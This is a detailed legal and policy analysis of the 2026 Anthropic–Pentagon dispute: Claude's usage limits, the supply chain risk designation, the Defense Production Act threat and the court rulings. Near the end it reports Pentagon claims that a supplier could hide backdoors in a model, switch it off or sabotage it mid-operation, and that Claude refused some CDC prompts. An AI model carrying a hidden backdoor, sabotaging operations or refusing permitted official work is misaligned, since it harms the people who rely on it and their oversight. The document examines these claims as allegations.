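The capture of Nicolás Maduro in January led to a second dispute. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the military had used Claude in the Venezuela operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic employee then asked Palantir what Claude had done in the raid. A senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon, which later accused Anthropic of questioning a military operation. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

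That month Amodei also published a long essay on the dangers of AI. He argued for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, including in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He discussed the subject again in a New York Times interview on February 12. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". News reports connected his remark to the talks with Anthropic. Reporters learned both sides' positions from unnamed "people familiar with the matter".

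Neither negotiator liked the coverage. In their emails, both mentioned the "noise", and Amodei complained about public statements by "senior administration officials". The Pentagon later held Anthropic's publicity against it, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that both sides had aired their views in public.

The private talks were making no progress. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he was hoping to hear Amodei's "revised POV", and Amodei restated the two limits. Michael called them "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". On February 15 Amodei tried to clear up what he thought was partly a misunderstanding. He opened his message by telling Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario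 Amodei*, 2026).

### The meeting of February 24

Hegseth met Amodei in Washington on Tuesday, February 24. He brought Michael, Parnell, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, top Pentagon acquisition official Michael Duffy and top Pentagon lawyer Earl Matthews. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, came with Amodei and later described the meeting in a court declaration that the government did not dispute.

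By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said he "would love to work with" the company. But he added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not say that Anthropic's models were unsafe, insecure or open to tampering, which is striking given the threat he was about to make.

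Axios reported that Hegseth also brought up the Maduro raid, and that Amodei denied Anthropic had raised concerns about it with Palantir. A senior defense official told Axios the meeting was "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source called it "cordial". Before the meeting, a defense official had said, "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them". Claude was then the only model the military used for its most sensitive work.

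At the end, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. A senior official, however, told Albergotti that Hegseth would do both.

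### What the Defense Production Act could do

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the day after the meeting, gave the most detailed analysis of the threat. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later supported Anthropic in the Washington case, but his article found serious arguments for the government too.

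The government regularly uses the act to make companies fill its orders first. That power would not have helped Hegseth, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms. He would have needed the act's broader, largely untested powers to make a company accept a contract and to allocate goods and services on conditions the president chooses. Presidents used these powers to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

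Whether they would have worked against Anthropic depended on what Hegseth ordered:

- **Dropping the contract restrictions.** The government could say that it wanted the same model on new terms, which the act's wording on conditions seems to allow. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its product and that it sold no unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the wording slightly favored the government.
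- **Retraining Claude.** An order to remove safeguards from the model itself would look much more like a demand for a new product, and the act does not clearly say that the government can compel a company to make one. Such an order might also violate the First Amendment if courts regard decisions about training a model as a form of expression.

A senior defense official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs "without any safeguards", which sounds like retraining. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built the two limits into its models, but the California court found that they were purely contractual, so an order that didn't require retraining might have been enough.

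Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by ignoring an order, so it would probably have complied under protest and asked a court to intervene. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not need to win such a case if the company gave in to the threat alone. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to this use of the act. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren said Congress had not passed it to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies".

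#### Were the two threats contradictory?

Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Rozenshtein also found them hard to reconcile. Judge Lin later cited the proposal to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

Michael's later account of the dispute suggests a reply. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported that defense leaders had realized how indispensable Anthropic was and seen the risk of losing access. On this view, the danger was the military's dependence on Claude, and both threats were ways to end Anthropic's leverage over the military. This view is coherent if "supply chain risk" has its everyday meaning, since a buyer can badly need a product and still doubt that the seller will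 keep providing it. But it fits Section 3252 poorly, because if the Pentagon had feared subversion by Anthropic, it would have had little reason to force the company to supply more software.

The administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat by February 27, according to Lawfare.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic and the Pentagon were still exchanging contract drafts in the last days before the deadline. Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's language seemed to "completely remove our redlines". On Thursday, February 26, Amodei made the company's refusal public.

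"We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," Amodei wrote. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it could choose contractors closer to its own vision. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and would prefer to keep serving the military with the two limits in place. If the Pentagon chose another provider, he wrote, Anthropic would help with the transition and keep its models available on its proposed terms for as long as necessary.

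## The announcement of February 27 and how far it went beyond the law

In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth's deadline for the company was still more than an hour away. Hegseth made his announcement on X a little over an hour after Trump's post. Michael had already used his official account to call Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

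Reporters treated Hegseth's words as an order already in force. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that under his order military contractors and their partners could no longer do any business with Anthropic. The Washington Times (2026) went further, reporting that companies could not do business with Anthropic if they wanted government contracts, though Hegseth had mentioned only the military. Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), saying that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted the company directly about the state of the talks.

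### Trump's order and the civilian agencies

Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and accused it of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He ordered agencies to stop using its technology at once and said the government would "not do business with them again". But he gave the Pentagon and agencies like it six months to phase the products out. He wrote that if Anthropic did not help during that time, he would use the full power of the presidency against it, with "major civil and criminal consequences to follow".

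Neither supply chain law supports an order this broad. Section 3252 applies only to the Pentagon's purchases, and a government-wide ban under FASCSA would require separate orders from three officials, after notice to the company. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the president's order had no apparent statutory basis and that agencies obeying it were acting on a social media post. A president may still have some constitutional authority over how agencies operate. In August, Judge Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked such authority, so she rejected its claim that he had exceeded his powers. She ruled against the order on other grounds.

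The agencies moved fast. The August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists what they did, mostly from their own emails and alerts:

- On the Friday itself, the General Services Administration announced that it would suspend Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment policy, blocked access to Claude.
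- At the State Department, an internal instruction told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove it as a subcontractor, "[p]er POTUS".
- On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, denied a request to authorize a Claude model.
- On Monday Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reposted the president's order and said his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products.
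- The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told Anthropic it was shutting Claude down. Other agencies acted more tentatively. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, suspended access "until further guidance". Anthropic later conceded that it had no evidence of any action by four of the bodies it sued, including the Social Security Administration and the National Endowment for the Arts. The order still applied to the arts agency, which, Lin pointed out, could no longer have used Claude to design its website.

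### The four parts of Hegseth's announcement

Hegseth spent most of his post denouncing Anthropic. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of "corporate virtue-signaling", and said its real aim was to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also mocked its "effective altruism", the name of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has many followers in AI safety. Near the end he made four statements that bore on what people had to do:

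1. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security.
2. He barred every "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.
3. He said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while it moved to "a better and more patriotic service".
4. He closed with the words "This decision is final."

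He did not cite a law for any of them, and neither had Trump.

The order to designate Anthropic is the easiest part of the announcement to defend. Both laws let the Secretary exclude a supplier, and nothing stops him from telling his staff to start the process. But he may act only after consulting officials and making written findings, and the government later produced no evidence that he had done either before he posted. He also told his staff to designate Anthropic rather than to determine whether it was a risk, so the officials who wrote the findings the following week already knew the conclusion he wanted.

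Sections 3252 and 4713 let the Pentagon exclude a supplier, but neither lets it make a supplier keep working through the six-month transition. This hardly mattered in practice, because Amodei had offered the day before to keep Claude available for as long as a handover took. Critics were more interested in what the six months implied about the danger. Anthony Kuhn, a managing partner at the law firm Tully Rinckey, noted in Defense One's *Pentagon's war on Anthropic based on 'dubious' legal thinking and ideology* (2026) that the military would keep using the software it had just called a risk. Endrias and Rozenshtein cited a Wall Street Journal report that US strikes in Iran had relied on Anthropic's technology hours after Trump's post.

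This objection is good but not conclusive. A defense official told Defense One that parts of U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had spent hundreds of hours training Claude for their work, and that replacing it would be neither quick nor easy. A commander who distrusted a supplier might reasonably prefer a slow exit to a sudden one mid-campaign. But the transition is much harder to reconcile with the emergency the Pentagon would have to claim to skip the advance notice that Section 4713 normally requires.

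The transition also conflicted with the commercial-activity ban. The Pentagon received Claude largely through Palantir and Amazon, which are both military contractors. Read literally, the ban forbade them to deal with Anthropic from that evening on, yet Hegseth expected Claude to keep running on their systems until late August. He presumably meant to exempt them but did not say so.

Neither law contains a ban like Hegseth's. The closest provision is the Secretary's power over subcontracts, which covers only what a contractor supplies to the Pentagon. Hegseth's ban also covered all other business a contractor did with Anthropic, whether buying from the company or selling to it.

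### Three invented companies

Suppose a small manufacturer sells valves to the Navy and uses Claude only to run its payroll. A cloud company rents storage to the Pentagon and, separately, hosts Claude for hospitals and banks. A third company, a subcontractor on a missile program, builds Claude into the missile's targeting software. The table shows what each company would have to do under Hegseth's announcement as written, and under each law if the Pentagon had validly excluded Anthropic.

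| | The announcement | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valve maker** (Claude for payroll) | Give up Claude or its Navy sales | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Cloud company** (Claude for civilian customers) | Stop hosting Claude and selling computing power to Anthropic, or give up its Pentagon business | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Missile subcontractor** (Claude inside the weapon) | End all business with Anthropic, or leave the missile program | Take Claude out of the missile | Take Claude out of the missile |

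The valve maker is safe under Section 3252 because it does not sell its payroll system to the Navy. Even the Navy's own payroll system would fall outside the law, because Congress left routine business software out of the definition of a covered system, as Just Security's *What Hegseth's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean* explains.

Section 4713 is not limited to national security systems, but it is still a law about what agencies buy. If the valve maker also sold the Navy an ordinary spare-parts ordering program with Claude inside it, the Pentagon could normally exclude Claude from that program under Section 4713 but not under Section 3252.

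Only the missile subcontractor has a real problem under the statutes, and it is a limited one. The company could keep using Claude for its accounts, marketing and civilian products. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer agreed that the Section 3252 designation would not forbid a contractor to write software for a national security system with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general license. So the subcontractor could use Claude to help write the missile's code, as long as Claude itself was not part of the missile.

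The announcement made none of these distinctions. Lin gave a similar example in her March 26 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). She wrote that a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not have served as a defense contractor.

### What the critics said the law did not allow

Within hours, Anthropic made the basic objection that Hegseth did "not have the statutory authority" for the ban, because a Section 3252 designation could affect only the use of Claude in Pentagon contract work. It told contractors that they could keep using Claude for any other purpose and told commercial customers that nothing had changed. Anthropic had an interest in reading the law this way, since it needed to keep its customers calm, but its reading conceded too much. Section 3252 covers only national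 security systems and the technology that goes into them, not all Pentagon contract work.

Lawyers with no stake in Anthropic agreed with the company that the ban went beyond the law. Kuhn said that Section 3252 did not let Hegseth bar private companies from working with one another. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026), the law firm's advice to contractors, found that Hegseth's position went beyond the statute's plain terms. Just Security described the statute as "a procurement authority, not a sanctions authority". Sanctions let a government forbid all dealings with a target, while a procurement power only lets it decide what it will buy and from whom. Section 3252 would not require a contractor to sell its shares in Anthropic, for example.

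Several critics called the ban a secondary boycott, which pressures a target by punishing those who trade with it. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that the government went to Congress when it wanted something similar against Huawei. Even the resulting law, Section 889, is milder than Hegseth's announced ban, because it still allows contractors some kinds of business with Huawei.

The ban threatened Anthropic most through its suppliers. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on computers it rents from Amazon and Google, both large Pentagon contractors. Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the announcement "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude". One brief in the California case called the government's measures "attempted corporate murder". Lin thought they "might not be murder" but found that they would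 cripple the company.

A group of industry associations, worried about their members, said in a brief in the same case that they did not know whether a company could still host Claude for "purely commercial customers with no defense connection", as the cloud company in the example does. They were also unsure whether the Pentagon would reject products already on sale that contained code written by Claude. An organization of small software developers raised the same question about free, shared code libraries, where a programmer may not know which parts an AI model wrote.

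Obeying the ban carried legal risks too. Kuhn warned that a contractor that stopped dealing with Anthropic because of an unlawful order might face a lawsuit from the company, depending on the court and the circumstances. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each wrongdoer responsible for the whole loss when several of them caused it.

Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University Law School, was more concerned about the effect on other technology companies. She told Defense One that she did not know how any company could make a major move while the government used "outlandish legal theories as a means to inflict maximum damage". Former intelligence and military officials wrote an open letter, reported by Semafor, that dealt more with policy than with the meaning of the statute and warned that the designation "sets a dangerous precedent".

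Some critics of the ban sympathized with the Pentagon in the underlying dispute. *War Department's secondary boycott strategy against Anthropic could backfire* (2026), an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, accepted that the Pentagon should stop buying from companies like Anthropic but objected to pressuring everyone else to do the same. Lin took a similar position in March, when she wrote that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and look for another supplier.

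### The government's defense of the announcement

The government's lawyers argued that the announcement was not a decision a court could review, and did not try to show that a law supported the ban. They said Hegseth had told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic, and the Pentagon had then gone through the formal process under Section 3252. They argued that any legal consequences came from the March designation, which covered only national security systems.

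Lin questioned the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton of the Justice Department, about this on March 24. Hamilton said he knew of no statute that allowed the ban and agreed that the statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". He added that the Pentagon did not intend to drop contractors over dealings with Anthropic unrelated to their military work. Lin asked why, in that case, Hegseth had made the statement. "I don't know," Hamilton replied. Lin told him she found that "pretty surprising", according to Law&Crime's *Pete Hegseth ran right into 'classic' violation of Constitution with 'Orwellian' directive*.

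Hamilton declined to agree formally to a court order blocking the ban. If the ban had no effect and nobody meant to enforce it, the government would apparently have lost nothing by agreeing. Hamilton said the Pentagon was "continuing to assess the situation" and would "take action as needed" against the risk from Anthropic.

Government lawyers have ordinary reasons to avoid consenting to an injunction, since officials who violate one can be held in contempt of court, so a refusal like this does not prove a hidden plan. But Hegseth could also have reassured contractors by withdrawing the sentence, and he had not. Lin concluded that the government was keeping its options open and that Anthropic still faced an immediate danger.

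Two days later Lin issued the injunction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) expressly names the commercial-activity ban and forbids the Pentagon to enforce it "in any manner" while the case continues. It also blocked Trump's order and the Section 3252 designation, but the whole injunction was delayed for a week so that the government could ask the appeals court for a stay. Michael called the ruling "a disgrace" and said it would disrupt Hegseth's ability to conduct operations with the partners he chooses. But Lin had stated in the order that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

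### The August ruling on the ban

By the summer, the government had conceded in writing that no statute supported the ban, and it no longer defended the ban on its merits. Its remaining argument was that courts could not review the ban. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can generally set aside an agency action only if it is "final," which usually means that the agency has finished deciding and that its decision has legal consequences.

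The government argued that Hegseth could not have meant his order literally, because he plainly lacked the power to issue one so broad. Lin saw that if an official's lack of authority made a decision unreviewable, the most clearly unlawful orders would be the hardest to challenge in court.

On August 27, Lin ruled that the ban was a final agency action. The Secretary had issued it himself in unqualified terms, called it final, and told companies to comply at once. The government itself wrote in one of its last briefs that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". Lin compared the announcement to an Environmental Protection Agency press release that said the agency would not consider certain studies that tested pesticides on people. An appeals court had treated that press release as a binding rule despite its informality.

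It was harder to decide whether legal consequences had followed, because the government said it had not planned to punish anyone. Lin reasoned that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so officials could enforce the ban by not giving a company its next contract, without ever mentioning Anthropic. Contractors had reason to take that possibility seriously, because several law firms had sent clients alerts about the announcement, and some had suggested that companies reconsider their ties to Anthropic.

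Lin treated the order to designate Anthropic differently. She said whether that order was final on its own was "a close call" and did not decide the question, because she found the formal designation unlawful in any case. The distinction makes sense because the Pentagon carried out a formal process after Hegseth told it to designate Anthropic, so the government could plausibly describe his order as a first step. No later document turned the commercial-activity ban into a narrower or more formal rule. The March letter on Section 3252 did not mention the announcement, and neither it nor anything issued with it withdrew the ban.

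The government had conceded that the ban had no basis in law, so once Lin found that the ban was final, she ruled that Hegseth had exceeded his authority. Courts sometimes leave an unlawful agency decision in force while the agency tries to repair it, and the government asked Lin to do that. She refused, in part because Hegseth had never had any authority to order a secondary boycott. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported the next day that the government was likely to fight the ruling. Six months after the announcement, Hegseth had still not withdrawn the ban.

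## The formal designation of March 2026 and its stated reasons

Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic on a Friday afternoon. Officials wrote most of the supporting documents on the following Monday and Tuesday, and Anthropic received its letters on Wednesday night. The only earlier document offered in support was a vendor's due diligence report of February 26, two days after Hegseth first made the threat. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in that report of the risks the Pentagon later described.

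| Date in 2026 | Document | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The Michael memo, four pages | Gave the Pentagon's reasons for treating Anthropic as a threat |
| March 3 | Joint recommendations by senior officials | Advised Hegseth that using Anthropic's products created a supply chain risk |
| March 3 | Hegseth's determinations | Designated Anthropic under Section 3252 and Section 4713 |
| Sent alongside the determinations | Six identical letters to congressional committees | Notified Congress |
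| March 4 | Two letters to Anthropic, dated March 3 | Notified the company of each designation, effective immediately |
| March 5 | Amodei's public statement | Confirmed that Anthropic had been designated |

The public learned of the formal designation on March 5, though CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* gives that as the date of the designation itself. Sources disagree on whether the order to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems within 180 days followed on March 5 or March 6.

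### What Hegseth decided and what he left out

Under Section 3252, Hegseth excluded Anthropic from Pentagon purchases for national security systems, as both a contractor and a subcontractor. The exclusion had no end date, though the company had 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used Section 4713 to the fullest extent the law allows, taking "all" of the actions it lists against "all" of Anthropic's products in "all" covered procurements. He also invoked the exception for urgent cases to skip the advance notice that a supplier normally gets. His entire explanation was one sentence stating that "an urgent national security interest" required immediate action, without identifying that interest.

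The Section 4713 letter to Anthropic did not mention the exception or give any facts supporting the designation. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it first saw the determination, the recommendation and the Michael memo on March 19, ten days after it sued.

Hegseth declared, as both laws require, that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available, but Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's record about which measures it had considered. Section 3252 also required Hegseth to discuss those measures in his notice to Congress. In the notice, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), he called the designation "necessary to protect our national security". None of his six letters discussed an alternative.

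Michael later declared in court that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, again without naming any. The government's lawyers eventually argued that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is a serious argument, because canceling the Pentagon's own contracts with Anthropic would have left Claude inside Palantir's software. But Michael had not made it in his memo, and the Pentagon could have tried writing limits on Claude into its contracts with companies like Palantir.

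Anthropic suggested several narrower measures in its brief. The Pentagon could have required Claude to pass tests before use, restricted it to certain missions, or excluded it only from systems that might plausibly involve autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. The last option would have matched the disagreement much more closely than a ban on every Anthropic product.

Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment for a Section 3252 designation to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it. He explained that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for assessing supply chain risks from AI. His office may well have known more about the technology, but he was also the Pentagon's negotiator, so he was judging the hostility of a company he was still bargaining with.

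### Narrower than the announcement

The letters covered much less than Hegseth's post on X. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) found that both applied only to Pentagon procurements and that the Section 3252 letter did not claim to cover commercial contracts. Within Pentagon procurements, however, the letters extended to Anthropic's affiliates and to products other than Claude.

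Anthropic quickly publicized the narrower scope. On March 5, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that "the vast majority of our customers" were unaffected. He read the designation as applying only when a customer used Claude "as a direct part of" a Pentagon contract, and said Anthropic would challenge it in court.

Amodei discussed only Section 3252 in that statement, although Anthropic had received notices under both laws. His description fits the broader Section 4713 better.

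The government soon described the scope in similar terms, telling the D.C. Circuit on March 19 that contractors could not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts". Lyskawa (2026) reported in *DOD Calls Anthropic's Supply Chain Risk Case Premature* that the Pentagon also argued that the designation was limited in scope. The two sides now largely agreed on what the Section 4713 designation covered but still disagreed about whether Anthropic was a risk.

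### The reasoning in the Michael memo

Michael wrote that what began as "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" with Anthropic had become "an unacceptable national security threat". He attributed the change to Anthropic's contract terms, its supposed demand to approve operations, its dealings with the press and its questions about a military operation. He also argued more generally that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate.

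#### The contract terms as a veto

Michael's first premise was that Anthropic sought "an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. He wrote that this met the definition of a supply chain risk in Section 3252, and his evidence was the terms themselves.

Anthropic replied that it had never tried to command a customer through its usage policy. During the talks, it had proposed contract language stating that it had no veto over operations. The two restrictions covered broad types of use, and the company claimed no right to review individual missions.

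Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's concern. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, he pointed to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". He has a point about planning, because a commander who intends to honor a contract cannot rely on Claude for a task that the contract may forbid, even if Anthropic has no way to block that use.

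Still, a restriction that both sides can read before signing is a poor example of sabotage or subversion, because the Pentagon could reject it and buy another model. Michael needed another reason to believe that Anthropic would secretly interfere with Claude if the military used it in ways the company disliked.

The government has also given conflicting accounts of how much the contract terms mattered. In March its lawyers wrote that it would have taken none of the disputed measures if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term. Later they argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights. If signing would have removed the danger, then the danger was mainly that the Pentagon lacked contractual permission; otherwise, the term offered no protection, because a dishonest supplier could have signed it too. The Pentagon might reply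 that agreement would have shown goodwill, but a signature given under threat of a government ban is weak evidence of that.

#### The supposed approval role

Michael's second premise was that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He cited no evidence for this in the memo. In a court declaration on March 24, he traced it to the negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting that the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the two restrictions.

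Anthropic denied ever asking for any "sort of approval role". Amodei wrote on March 5 that the company's two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", which he regarded as the military's job. Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

Even if Michael remembered the meeting correctly, he described a narrower arrangement than the one in his memo. Anthropic would have been offering to relax a ban in an emergency. The military would not have needed to call the company before using Claude to analyze intelligence or plan an ordinary strike. But an officer facing an attack would have needed a private company's permission for any use the ban covered, and the Pentagon had good reason to reject that. It could have refused the clause or insisted on a written exception that required no call.

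#### Negotiating through the press

Michael accused Anthropic of using the Pentagon's "good faith negotiations" for its own public relations and of acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also objected to "the public statements of Anthropic's CEO and others". The Pentagon's files included Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI, his February interview with The New York Times, and news coverage of the talks.

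Anthropic replied in its brief that openness was an unlikely sign of sabotage, since a company planning to disrupt military operations would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and stayed in the supply chain. That argument is persuasive about the company's behavior before the designation. It does not rule out a supplier becoming dangerous after a bitter public quarrel, but Michael identified no actual attempt by Anthropic to disrupt anything.

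In the California case, the Pentagon's lawyers later argued that the Pentagon would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without making any public statements. This helped them answer the claim that the Pentagon was punishing speech, but it is hard to reconcile with the memo, in which Michael listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the things that made the risk worse.

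#### The questioned operation

Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He considered this especially serious because the existing contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted that use.

In a declaration on March 17, he said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software for operations. This resembles press accounts in which an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role in the Maduro raid, but Lin names neither the operation nor the software company in her ruling.

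The Pentagon's record does not show what the executive was worried about, if anything. The question could have been whether Claude was capable of the task, or whether the operation was legal or moral. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the February 27 announcement, Amodei also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

Such a question might reasonably alarm a military customer, especially if it implied that the supplier wanted to judge secret missions. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so asking a partner was also an ordinary way to find out whether the product worked or the customer was following the contract. Unless the executive's exact words are known, the incident is weak evidence of hostility and even weaker evidence of planned sabotage.

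#### An opaque model from a hostile supplier

Michael argued on technical grounds that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". Nobody can fully inspect a large language model's reasoning by reading its code, so a supplier might hide a bias or a backdoor (a secret way to get into the model or change its behavior). He also warned about "drift", in which Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would have to run "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

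Anthropic replied that all large language models are opaque. It said the concern about drift also applied to other companies' models and rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works in military systems, where an installed model does not change on its own. The company answered the Pentagon's concern about its foreign employees by saying that many leading AI companies employ foreigners. It denied that it could reach a model the military had already installed.

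Opacity can still be harmful despite these answers, and a buyer may sensibly reject an opaque product from a supplier it distrusts while accepting one from a supplier it trusts. But if every model is opaque, opacity cannot explain why the Pentagon designated only Anthropic. That part of the case depended on Michael's claim that the company was hostile, which he based on the contract dispute, the press coverage and the questioned operation.

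The government's main example of Claude failing an official user was from 2025, when it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin's ruling cites both of Michael's March declarations on the subject. It also quotes an email from the earlier negotiations, in which Anthropic said the agency had been using "our commercial model" and the problem was "now almost resolved". So Michael had already heard an innocent explanation when he wrote his memo.

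An unexpected refusal like this could be dangerous in a military operation, even if nobody intended harm. But testing the military version on the tasks it would perform addresses that problem more directly than calling its maker hostile.

Michael concluded from all this that the risk was "fully mature" and unacceptable. Lin rejected his reasoning in August under Section 3252, while the D.C. Circuit majority upheld the designation under Section 4713 in September.

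### The events of March 4

Michael kept trying to make a deal after he finished the memo. On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, he emailed Amodei about Anthropic's latest draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, after consulting the Pentagon's lawyers. He apparently attached new contract language, and he said he was "running out of time". Hegseth's letter reached Anthropic at 8:48 that evening, according to the company's complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*.

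The email is hard to reconcile with the memo. Two days earlier, Michael had called Anthropic a hostile party that might tamper with Claude during a war, and new contract language would not have made such a supplier safe. The email makes more sense if the Pentagon's real concern was the "all lawful uses" term, which a deal could have settled.

In court, the government's lawyers cited the continuing talks as evidence that the designation was not about Anthropic's speech. If it had been, they said, the Pentagon would have stopped negotiating after the company's public statements. The talks do show that officials were still willing to work with a critic, but not why they would work with a company they suspected of sabotage.

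The same day, the technology news site The Information published a message that Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff on February 27, within hours of the posts by Trump and Hegseth. OpenAI had just announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Amodei called the reported safety measures in that deal "safety theater" and wrote that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about it was "just straight up lies". He believed the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its two restrictions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that he had also insulted OpenAI's employees.

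Amodei apologized the next day for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He denied that Anthropic had leaked it and called it an outdated assessment. He also said the company had been having "productive conversations" with the Pentagon over the previous several days, which fits Michael's email.

Michael cited the article in his declaration of March 17, and the government relied on it in court. But Hegseth had signed the determinations the day before the article appeared, and Lin found no sign that the Pentagon knew of the message at the time. The leak may have made a last-minute deal harder, but it could not have been a reason for the designation. Amodei also wrote the message after Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of betrayal, so its angry tone is weak evidence of how the company regarded the Pentagon before then.

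## Whether Anthropic could alter Claude inside military systems

The most alarming charge in Michael's memo was that Anthropic, if it felt the military had crossed its red lines, might make Claude "stop working" or cause "some other disastrous action" that endangered troops, perhaps in the middle of an operation. The charge would have justified strong measures if it had been true, because no army could safely go to war with software that an unfriendly supplier could switch off.

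The Pentagon made three claims about Claude that the dispute often ran together:

- Anthropic could shut down or change a model that the military was already using.
- A model in use could "drift", or gradually get worse.
- Anthropic could train a hidden behavior into a future model before delivering it.

The claims about shutdown and drift depend on how the military runs Claude, and the evidence on that is fairly clear. The claim about hidden behavior in a future model is harder to assess, and by the summer of 2026 the Pentagon's technical case in California relied almost entirely on it.

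### How the military runs Claude

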